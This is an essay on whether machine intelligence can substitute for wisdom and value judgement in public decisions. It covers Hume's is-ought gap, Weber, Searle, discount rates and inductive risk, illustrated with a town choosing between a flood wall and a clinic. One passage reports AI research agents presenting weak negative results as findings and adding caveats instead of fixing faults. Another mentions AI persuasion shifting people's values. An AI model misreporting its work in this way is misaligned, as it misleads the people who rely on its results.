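# Whether greater machine intelligence can substitute for wisdom and value judgement in public decisions

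## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Whether greater machine intelligence can substitute for wisdom and value judgement in public decisions is a question in political philosophy and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A public decision, such as a budget, a law or a rule for rationing medical care, is a choice that a political community makes, or that someone makes on its behalf, and that binds its members. Such choices draw on knowledge of how the world works and express what people care about. Some people expect that AI systems, as they improve, will settle many of the questions now settled through politics. Others reply that greater intelligence, however advanced, cannot determine what kind of society people should want.

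Much of the dispute depends on what "intelligence" means. For machines, the most useful definition is capability, or how well a system answers questions and reaches the goals people give it. A capable route planner finds the fastest road to the hospital, but the driver chooses the destination. This definition leaves open the question in dispute, which is whether a very capable system would also choose good goals.

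### A flood wall or a clinic

Suppose a town can afford one of two projects. Engineers expect a flood wall to save 10 people aged about 75, each with 10 years left to live. Doctors expect a clinic to save 4 people aged about 30, each with 50 years left. The wall would save more lives (10 against 4), but the clinic would save more years of life (4 × 50 = 200, against 10 × 10 = 100).

These numbers are factual inputs, meaning statements about how things are, or about what would follow from an action, that evidence can support or refute. The engineers may have misjudged the river, and a better model of it would correct their numbers. Getting these inputs right takes capability. Even if the forecast were perfect, the council would still have to decide whether to count lives or years. That decision is a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what is good, right or more important, including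 how much of one good to give up for another.

The councillors could combine the two measures by giving each project *a* points for every death it prevents, whatever the person's age, and *b* points for every year of life it adds. The wall then scores 10*a* + 100*b* and the clinic 4*a* + 200*b*, so the wall wins when 6*a* is greater than 100*b*, or when *a* is more than about 17 times *b*. The council should therefore build the wall if it thinks saving a person is worth more than about 17 extra years of life, on top of the years that person gains, and the clinic if it thinks the figure is lower. A machine can do this algebra at once and show the councillors what their choice commits them to, but the forecast doesn't contain a value for the ratio of *a* to *b*.

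Better facts do sometimes end the argument. If a new survey of the river showed that the wall would save 25 people of the same age, the wall would save more lives (25 against 4) and more years of life (250 against 200). People who count lives and people who count years could then both vote for it without either group conceding. How many real disputes would end this way is an empirical question.

Facts also bear on some of the things people value. Something has final value for people who want it for its own sake, and instrumental value for people who want it only because it leads to something else. A councillor might favour the clinic because it would keep young families in the town. That reason is instrumental, so evidence that young families leave anyway would defeat it. The same evidence would not weaken the reasoning of a councillor who favours the clinic because a person of 30 has had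 less of life than a person of 75.

Wisdom is harder to define, and philosophers and psychologists have rival theories of it. A working definition is good judgement about what matters, and about what to do when aims conflict, knowledge is incomplete and no rule settles the case. A wise mayor might remember that after the last flood the town promised a wall to the people by the river, or notice that one neighbourhood has lost every such vote for a decade, though a total of lives or years would include neither fact.

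### Two views of what more intelligence would do

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, takes the hopeful view in *The World Needs More Intelligence*, arguing that "we are much better off as a society with more intelligence", human or artificial. He says people have become cleverer and better educated over the centuries, and he counts this as a major driver of progress. He also argues that a skilled doctor or a patient tutor is expensive because human intelligence costs a lot to raise and train, and that AI could make intelligence cheap.

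Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions", and much depends on what "good" means. A good decision about the wall and the clinic requires a view about lives and years. If intelligence already includes such a view, then more of it is better almost by definition, but it still has to be shown that AI companies are building intelligence in that sense and not capability alone. Ng grants that other things matter too, such as how to share the wealth that AI creates. But that is itself a large public decision, and people disagree about it for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent they are.

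Newer statements from AI companies also call for more intelligence, and are more explicit about who should choose its ends. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also favoured limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and treated the kind of world to build as something for people to choose deliberately. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out a philosophy for superintelligence in his letter *The Future is for Everyone*, and counted what people direct it towards among the defining questions of the age. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that he also argued in the letter that no single superintelligent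 system could reflect humanity's competing values.

A bolder view is that superintelligence will transform society by itself and overcome whatever now slows change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The three researchers think AI is transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast it transforms society.

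The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more sceptical. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he grants for the sake of argument that machines will surpass people in some respects, but argues that "the binding constraint on economic growth today is simply not insufficient intelligence". His best example responds to an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners dread the digging, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

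These obstacles differ in kind. The finance minister, who ranks water below some other use of the money, is making the same sort of judgement as the town council. The gangs obstruct the project through armed force, not because they have a different view of what a good society is. Fukuyama is probably too quick to conclude that a machine that understood the obstacles could not overcome them. A better plan might compensate the workers or spread the cost over thirty years, and finding such a plan takes capability. So the water example is good evidence that knowing the right design is not enough, but weaker evidence that intelligence has little to offer politics.

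A planner can do less about some conflicts. Two people can agree on every fact of embryology and still disagree about abortion, because they start from different premises about what a fetus is owed and what a woman may decide about her own body. *The hard problems for superintelligence*, an essay that lists problems more intelligence would barely help solve, describes values as "often starting points, not conclusions". It adds that an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might still shift people's values, in ways that could be deeply unsafe. The disagreement would then end without anyone having shown which side was right.

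### What AI can do in late 2026

AI now does work that very few people, or none, could do alone. The newsletter *AI #196* reported in November that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI has also improved quickly at ordinary technical work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long the hardest software tasks they can manage take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts that length at about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT and about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, although METR's range for the second figure is 5 to 66 hours. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own)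 complete 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Most of these achievements have results that a person or a program can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on such verifiable tasks and how it performs on open-ended ones, where no one can specify success in advance. Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

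The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small, handmade datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of the model credit unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. However, a second model repeated nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one company's software.

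The reason for the gap is partly technical. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success and works best where a program can check success automatically. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy therefore expects the biggest gains in areas like code and mathematics and smaller ones in writing or consulting, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. The same bias affects the measurements. In a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledged that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" in its tasks.

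METR has since tried to add some judgement back into its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published on 20 November. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. Even so, METR rated some newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The gap between models' intelligence and their judgement may be growing because intelligence is improving faster, even though judgement is improving too.

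The chasm does not separate facts from values. Choosing a good dataset is open-ended, but it serves a goal someone else has set, and a more capable agent could learn to do it well. Even if next year's agents write excellent papers, the town will still have to weigh lives against years, so the sceptics' argument about values does not depend on the agents failing.

### Four things "substitute" could mean

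A town that asks whether a machine could take over the choice between the wall and the clinic might mean any of four things.

The standard objection to the idea that a machine could derive values from facts is the is-ought gap, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from factual premises alone. If the claim is true, even a machine with complete knowledge of the river, the patients and human psychology could not deduce from those facts alone that the town ought to build the clinic. Greater capability would not help, because it would only add more factual premises.

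A more modest machine would take its values from the residents. It would survey them or infer how each one weighs a life against a year of life, then combine the answers. How residents weigh the two is a fact about them, so a more capable machine could estimate it better. But combining the answers requires a rule. Suppose three residents put the ratio of *a* to *b* at 5, 10 and 60. Two of the three ratios are below 17, so a majority vote picks the clinic. The average is 25, which picks the wall. Even if the machine's estimates of all three ratios were exact, someone would still have to choose between the vote and the average.

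Or the machine might judge ethics better than people do. It would then form a better opinion of the ratio than the residents have, instead of reporting theirs. This assumes either that there are moral truths or only that some reasoning about moral questions is sounder than other reasoning. The Experimental History blog essay *Infinite midwit* rejects the idea. It distinguishes "objective" intelligence, which handles problems with checkable answers, from the "subjective" kind needed for questions such as how to live a good life, and argues that nobody can train the subjective kind into a machine. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. But that result applies to the models of 2026, and the improvement in designing tests is a reason to doubt that work without an answer key is wholly beyond machines.

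Finally, the machine might hold the authority to decide, so that its verdict binds the town whether or not the council agrees. Good judgement does not obviously confer this authority. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation is best, but still may not operate without the patient's consent. Authority can also shift without anyone granting it. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives its author's personal views, imagines companies whose AI systems negotiate, invest and invent better than any human staff. Managers who intervene only slow these companies down, so competition rewards owners who leave the decisions to the AI. A council could lose its authority in a similar way, by accepting the machine's recommendation every year because overruling it takes time and invites blame. A town could also give up the decision openly, by holding a proper vote to bind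 itself to a lottery or a crude formula that nobody considers wise.

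## Can facts alone tell a government what to do?

If the is-ought gap is real, no machine could deduce from the facts alone whether to choose the flood wall or the clinic. The classic argument for the gap is a single paragraph written nearly three centuries ago.

### Hume's missing premise

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about the books on morality he had read. They began with proofs that God exists or descriptions of human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then switched without warning to sentences that all contained "ought". Hume wanted someone to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

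The complaint is about valid inference. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Consider this one:

1. The clinic would add 200 years of life and the wall would add 100.
2. So the town ought to build the clinic.

A councillor who counts lives can accept the first line and reject the second without contradiction. To make the argument valid, someone has to add that the town ought to build whichever project adds more years of life, which is what the councillors disagree about. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives a religious argument with the same structure. "God commands that I do X" does not imply "I ought to do X" until someone adds that people ought to do what God commands, which is already a moral principle.

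Hume also held a bolder view. He wrote that however we examine a wilful murder, we find motives, passions and thoughts, but we don't find the vice until we notice our own feeling of disapproval. Pigden separates this view from the point about inference, which readers often confuse with it, and notes that philosophers who believed in objective moral truths readily accepted the point about inference. That point is only that an argument for a policy needs a premise about what matters. It leaves open where that premise comes from and whether it can be true regardless of what anyone thinks.

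### Weber's division of labour

The German sociologist Max Weber applied a similar distinction to government in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He and two colleagues were taking over a journal that published research and criticised legislation, and he had to explain how a scientific journal could do both. He answered that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", but it can help people see what they can do and, in some circumstances, what they actually want.

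Under this rule, Weber thought researchers could still establish whether a proposed means will achieve its end. They could trace the side effects, so that people know how pursuing the end would harm other things they value. They could also identify the principle behind a demand and check whether someone's demands are consistent with one another. But the person who has to act weighs the values involved "according to his own conscience and his personal view of the world".

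Weber thought people were most likely to miss the value premise when everybody shared it. Factory inspection and poor relief looked like technical problems because their goals seemed self-evident. On larger questions of social policy, people disagreed about the goals, and the larger the question, the less the data could settle it. Weber also denied that compromise is more scientific than taking a side. In his view, a position halfway between two parties was not "even by a hair's breadth" closer to scientific truth than a position at either extreme. A machine that advised the town to split its money between a lower wall and a smaller clinic would therefore also be making a value judgement, though its advice might look neutral.

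Many social scientists now reject Weber's ideal of a value-neutral social science, but Hammersley (2017) argues that they have mostly misunderstood it and that it is largely sound. One common worry is that researchers' values shape their factual findings, as Weber admitted they often did. Separately, a council would need a reason to act on the findings even if they were free of this influence.

### Searle's promise

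The best-known attempt to refute Hume begins with five dollars. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a chain of five statements:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay it.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay it.
5. Jones ought to pay it.

The argument starts with a fact and ends with an "ought". Searle gets from the first statement to the second by adding only more facts, such as that Jones was speaking seriously and not acting in a play. The third follows from the meaning of "promise", since to promise is to take on an obligation. The last two steps assume that other things are equal, meaning that nobody has a reason to think the obligation is void or overridden. Searle claims that none of these additions is a moral principle.

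A successful derivation of this kind would matter a great deal to governments because they often make promises. If the town promised a wall to the people by the river after the last flood, a machine could read the council's minutes and deduce that, other things being equal, the town ought to build it.

Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* sets out the two standard replies. James and Judith Thomson attacked the proviso that other things are equal. It means, for example, that Jones has no destitute relative whose need for the money outweighs Smith's claim, and that looks like a moral judgement. Searle's answer was that he could move the proviso into the conclusion, which would then read "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" and would still be an "ought" derived from facts. Pigden agrees that this version of the argument survives the Thomsons' objection.

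The other reply, from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, is stronger. Hare treated promising as a game whose rules a person can understand without accepting. William Godwin, a radical writer of the 1790s, understood them but didn't accept them. He held that you ought to do what is just, and ought not to do what is unjust, whether or not you have promised to do it. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he knew what a promise was, so the duty to keep promises can't be part of the meaning of the word.

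Pigden makes the point with duelling, a practice people have since abandoned. In 1829 the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him to a duel. These facts imply that Winchelsea ought, by the rules of duelling, to apologise or fight, but not that he morally ought to do either. Many people at the time thought duelling barbaric. Similarly, Searle's facts establish that Jones ought to pay by the rules of promising. To conclude that he morally ought to pay, Searle needs the premise that people morally ought to follow those rules. Flew (1964) argues in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* that this premise enters when a speaker uses the word "promise" without reservation, and so endorses the institution, instead of describing from outside what other people call promising.

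Searle later replied that obligations require consent and that Winchelsea had never consented to duel. Pigden answers that people throughout history have believed they had obligations they never consented to, for example as subjects born under a king. That seems enough to refute Searle's reply, at least as a claim about what the word "obligation" means.

Searle's argument still leaves machines a useful role. Much of public administration consists of applying existing rules, and a capable system could deduce from statutes, contracts and minutes what a council is legally bound to do. It could not deduce in the same way whether a particular law deserves obedience, or whether the old promise about the wall should outweigh the clinic.

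### Prior's puzzle

The logician Arthur Prior posed a harder problem for Hume in 1960, using only elementary logic. Prior used a different example, but his argument also applies to the town. If it rained on Monday, it follows that either it rained on Monday or the town ought to build the clinic, because adding "or" and any other statement to a true statement leaves it true.

If it rained on Monday, it follows that "either it rained on Monday or the town ought to build the clinic". If that either–or sentence is a value judgement, then a value judgement follows from a fact about the weather. If it is a factual statement, it can serve as a factual premise. Suppose that it is true and that it did not rain on Monday. It then follows that the town ought to build the clinic. In both cases, a value judgement follows from facts alone.

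Pigden replied in 1989 that the "ought" in the first argument plays no part in making it valid. The argument stays valid if "the town ought to build the clinic" is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", though no one would think it had shown anything about hedgehogs. He proved that, at least in standard logic, a term that appears in a valid argument's conclusion but not in its premises can always be replaced with another of the same grammatical type without making the argument invalid, so an "ought" that appears only in the conclusion could never guide a decision.

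Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a different proof, which the town's dispute illustrates in simplified form. If all the facts stay fixed and only the standard for what counts as ideal changes, say from saving the most lives to adding the most years, "The town ought to build the clinic" switches from false to true. The engineers' forecast doesn't change, so it can be true while the "ought" is false, which means the "ought" does not follow from it. The second half of Prior's puzzle fails for a related reason. If it did not rain, the either–or sentence can be true only if the town ought to build the clinic, so the two premises together already contained the value judgement.

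Russell's version of the law has an exception that matters for policy. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, and the town cannot possibly finish a wall before spring, it follows that it is false that the town ought to do so. Russell allows for this by saying that facts never entail an "ought" unless they make it true under every standard of the ideal. Every standard, whether it counts lives, years or anything else, rules out an impossible project. Facts can therefore eliminate options, but where two standards favour different options among those left, facts alone cannot determine which is right.

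The same reasoning explains why the better river survey could end the councillors' argument. It found that the wall would save more lives and more years of life, so every standard the councillors held now favoured the wall. The survey still did not entail that the town ought to build it, because someone might hold a third standard that favours the clinic.

Hume's law is also less particular to morality than it first appears. Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, points out that Russell proves several such barriers together. For example, no set of facts about the past entails a substantive claim about the future, and no set of particular cases entails a general law. Nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false, so the is-ought gap doesn't support that conclusion about value judgements either.

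Engineers cannot deduce the next flood from past ones, yet they forecast floods, and some forecasts are much better than others. A machine might likewise reach good value judgements without deducing them from facts. But engineers can check a forecast against the next flood, while it is hard to name an event that would test the claim that a life is worth 17 extra years. Anyone who expects machines to improve at value judgement as they have at forecasting needs another way to test those judgements.

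### How facts change what people want

Facts are still relevant to values. Hume accepted that they can change what people do by correcting two kinds of mistake, which he illustrated with a piece of fruit. A man may want the fruit because it looks delicious from a distance, when it actually tastes foul. Or he may be right about the taste but choose a way of reaching it that won't work.

Many public disagreements may involve mistakes of this sort, since governments pursue most of their aims for the sake of something else. Facts can also expose conflicts between aims. A party might promise to cut taxes, raise spending and reduce the national debt, and a sound forecast of revenue might show that it can do any two of these but not all three. The party would then have to drop one promise, though the forecast wouldn't determine which. A government that could see such conflicts years in advance would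 make better decisions even if its values never changed.

The American philosopher John Dewey went further, arguing in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that ends are provisional and that people revise them as they find out what it takes to achieve them. He therefore rejected the idea, which Weber's division of labour can suggest, that people first settle their ends and then ask experts for the means. He borrowed a tale from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses whenever they want pork. Someone who called the pork good in itself, whatever the means, would be reasoning as the villagers did, because a sensible judgement about whether the pork is worth having has to take into account the loss of the house.

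If Dewey is right, a machine that could trace a policy's consequences in detail would help the councillors form their ends as well as serve them. One objection is that each revision still depends on some other value. The villager who gives up pork when she learns it would mean losing her house does so because she wants somewhere to live. Dewey could accept this, since nobody has to start without values. It is also consistent with Hume, because the values are among the premises from the start.

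Dewey's method reaches its limit when people learn the same facts and revise their ends in different directions. If two councillors learned that the wall would mean closing the maternity ward, one might abandon the wall while the other regretfully kept it. Climate policy experts have a dispute of this kind, and each side knows exactly what the other's assumptions imply.

### The climate discount rate

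A government that spends money on cutting emissions today will prevent damage that mostly falls on people not yet born. To compare the two it needs a social discount rate, the percentage by which it marks down costs and benefits for each year they lie in the future. Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. Growth is a factual input, though it is hard to forecast over a century.

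η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it matters a quarter as much. If incomes grow 2% a year, people in 100 years will be about seven times as rich as people today. A dollar of damage to them then counts about a seventh as much as a dollar of damage today if η is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η is 2.

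The remaining term, δ (delta), gives less weight to people's welfare simply because it comes later, however rich or poor they are. At 0.1% a year, suffering a century from now counts for about nine-tenths as much as the same suffering today, and at 1.5% it counts for less than a quarter as much.

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, used values close to δ = 0.1% and η = 1. He saw no good reason to give people less weight because they are born later, and included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. William Nordhaus, the American economist who built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, used values close to δ = 1.5% and η = 2 in *A Question of Balance* (2008). The table applies both pairs of values to $1 million of damage in 100 years, under different forecasts of growth.

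| Growth per year | Counted today with δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | Counted today with δ = 1.5%, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $125,000 (r = 2.1%) | $4,700 (r = 5.5%) |
| 1.3% | $249,000 (r = 1.4%) | $18,000 (r = 4.1%) |
| 0% | $905,000 (r = 0.1%) | $226,000 (r = 1.5%) |

With growth at 2%, the damage counts for about 26 times as much under Stern's values as under Nordhaus's. A better growth forecast could change both valuations a great deal, and slower growth would bring them closer together. Even with no growth, when η drops out of the formula, they differ by a factor of four because Stern and Nordhaus use different values of δ.

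Nordhaus's defence is that economists should choose δ and η so that the formula matches the returns people actually demand when they save and invest, not on philosophical grounds. He put those returns at around 5.5%. The argument has force because, at that return, $4,700 invested today would grow to about $1 million in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage. A government that spent $100,000 now to prevent the damage would leave future people worse off than if it had invested the money for them.

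Critics, among them the philosopher John Broome, reply that following the market is itself an ethical choice. The argument from investment works only if someone sets the money aside and it reaches the people who suffer the damage. Market returns also reflect how living savers trade off their own spending at different dates, and people who will be born in 2100 take no part in those trades. To get from "savers demand 5.5%" to "the government ought to discount climate damage at 5.5%", Nordhaus needs the premise that the government should treat future generations as today's savers treat their own later years. He could defend that premise on democratic grounds, since it respects the choices of the people a government answers to, but it is still a value judgement, though a respectable one, and bond and share prices can't establish it.

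In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers what the discount rate should be. They noted that governments had taken advice on discounting almost entirely from economists, who may have no special expertise in what one generation owes another. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 29 philosophers with expertise in discounting took part. As a group, they strongly supported a rate of 2% after inflation. In the team's earlier survey of more than 200 experts, mostly economists, more than three-quarters had also been comfortable with 2%. When Nesje and colleagues put the experts' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's own model, it recommended policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets.

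So people with different values can sometimes agree on a number, as the councillors could agree on the wall. The philosophers' agreement was limited, though, because they differed over the ethics behind the number. One thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are closer to us, which would justify a higher δ than Stern's.

Ben Groom, a co-author of the survey, said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that he hoped the agreement would help new guidance through the American government. In November 2023 the White House budget office adopted a standard discount rate of 2%, replacing the 3% and 7% it had used since 2003. On 31 January 2025 President Trump, in an executive order on deregulation, told the office to revoke the new guidance and bring back the old. At 2%, $1 million of damage in 100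 years counts as about $138,000 today, while at 7% it counts as about $1,150. Both rates came from markets, the 2% from government bond yields and the 7% from the average pre-tax return on private capital, so officials who wanted simply to follow the market would still have had to choose which one.

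## Can the factual analysis be kept free of values?

Weber's division of labour assumes that experts can finish the factual analysis before anyone applies values to it. If he was right, a council could leave the river forecast to a machine and keep the choice between lives and years for itself. Many philosophers of science think he was wrong, at least about research that guides policy, because experts have already made value judgements by the time they report a finding. The philosopher Matthew Brown notes that most specialists reject the ideal of value-free science. One of their main arguments concerns inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. How serious such an error would be depends on values.

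### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that values enter the work of science itself, not only the choice of what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms.

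Decision theory turns this idea into a rule. Suppose a town must decide tonight whether to evacuate the streets by the river. A false alarm would empty the streets for nothing, at a cost of C1. A miss would leave people at home during a flood, at a cost of C2. If the probability of a flood is *p*, evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the flood doesn't come. Staying has an expected cost of *p* × C2. The town should therefore evacuate when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which rearranges to:

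*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The harms from a missed flood or a false alarm include deaths, fear and lost trust as well as lost money, so comparing them takes a value judgement. Suppose two councillors both accept a forecast that the river has a 10% chance of flooding. One thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for evacuating is 1/20, or 5%, and she would evacuate. The other thinks a miss is 4 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and he would not.

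A better forecaster could often end their dispute. Suppose the town has ten nights a year with a 10% forecast, and a new model can sort them into nine nights at 1% and one at 91%. The average is still 10%, but both councillors would now stay on the nine nights and evacuate on the other. Their values lead to different decisions only when the forecast is between 5% and 20%, and a sharper model produces fewer forecasts in that range. Better forecasts help less when one mistake is vastly worse than the other. Someone who thinks a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm would evacuate at a risk of about one in a million, and few forecasts can rule out a danger with that much confidence.

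### Reporting a probability instead

The scientists could report "10%" and let the councillors apply their own thresholds. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that a scientist's proper job is to report probabilities in this way. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine from which a sample had tested clean. The probability that the whole batch is safe might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly, so the scientist should give both the probability and let each decide.

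Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey's answer seems stronger for forecasts. A forecaster can give the best available number without declaring it certain enough for any particular purpose. Over the years, people can check whether floods follow about a tenth of the forecasts that gave a 10% chance of one.

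Jeffrey admitted that his account had great difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them. The threshold rule also assumes that people want the lowest expected loss. A more cautious rule, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, a town following minimax would evacuate however small the chance of a flood. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible in some conditions, and he said there was no account of what those conditions were.

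Advisers may also have little control over the form of their answer. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by considering how they must communicate their results. For example, a flood service that issues only yellow, amber and red warnings has to turn 10% into a colour, and whoever draws the line between amber and red has chosen a threshold. Capable machines could help by asking the vet and the doctor separately how bad each mistake would be, and working out a different answer for each. But a town deciding whether to evacuate a street would still need one threshold for everybody.

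### Three readings of the same slides

Even a bare probability is the product of earlier choices. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that scientists also risk error when they choose a method, record their data and interpret the results, and that the people who later use the findings may never see those risks. Her main example was dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats that became central to its regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers on three occasions, and Douglas gives their counts:

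| Reading of the slides | Undosed rats with liver tumours | Rats on the middle dose with liver tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, original study | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| 1990, at the paper industry's request | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

In 1990, seven pathologists examined liver slides from a dioxin study in animals, using new standards meant to make classification easier, but they disagreed so much that they resorted to majority votes. A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which could expose the public to more of it, while one who treats them all as cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Scientists often guard against such leanings by hiding which animals received the chemical, but that could not fully work here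 because other liver damage on the slides revealed the higher doses.

Regulators also had to decide whether dioxin has a safe dose. Some toxicologists assume that every poison has one, while others compare dioxin to radiation, which carries some risk of cancer at any exposure. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1% rise in cancer, so it could not show whether a safe dose exists. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

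In Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence to demand, given the harm each error would do, but they never count as evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe whatever suits them. She also accepts that values hardly matter where the chance of error is tiny, or where an error would affect nothing outside the research. All three readings showed significantly more tumours at the middle dose than in undosed rats, so they differed on the size of the effect, not on whether there was one.

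A machine could classify slides far more consistently than seven pathologists, but someone would have to show it which borderline growths to count as tumours. A system that copied the 1980 reading would report three times as many tumours at the middle dose as one that copied the 1990 reading.

### Words that describe and judge at once

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that values also enter factual analysis through its vocabulary. A historian who writes that a king's unusual cruelty provoked several rebellions is describing the king and explaining the rebellions, but is also condemning him. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such words could be split into a neutral description and a separate attitude. Putnam replied that nobody can give the neutral description of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym, and that a person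 has to understand what is wrong with cruelty to know which new cases the word fits.

Suppose a town's median household income is $30,000, and its analysts count a household as poor if it has less than 60% of the median, or $18,000. If every income doubled while prices stayed the same, the line would rise to $36,000 and the same number of households would count as poor. If the analysts had instead fixed the line at $18,000, they would have reported a fall in poverty. The first measure defines poverty as falling too far behind other people, and the second defines it as being unable to buy enough. A machine told to reduce poverty at the lowest cost would recommend different policies depending on which measure it used.

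Putnam's point is less damaging for "poverty" than for "cruel", because analysts can replace "poverty" with two precise measures and publish both. They would still have to decide which to put in the headline.

### Advice with the uncertainty left in

Publishing both measures is an example of the approach the philosopher Gregor Betz defended in 2013. He conceded that when evidence is uncertain, accepting a plain claim such as "dioxin has a safe dose" can involve a value judgement. But he denied that advisers have to make plain claims. They could report all three readings of the slides and work out the results with and without a safe dose. They could also make conditional statements, such as "if there is a safe dose, then this limit protects the public", or say only that a harm is possible. Betz thought advisers could weaken their claims until the claims were as certain as the fact that coal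 burns. His model was the United Nations climate panel's guidance to its authors, which allows them to state a full range of probabilities only when their knowledge supports it.

Betz's reason was that if experts' values shape the findings, a handful of experts is choosing goals that elected institutions should set. He wanted to avoid *values laundering*, in which someone presents a value judgement as a technical result. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* reaches a similar conclusion for cases where the plain claim would depend on standards of evaluation that are not widely shared.

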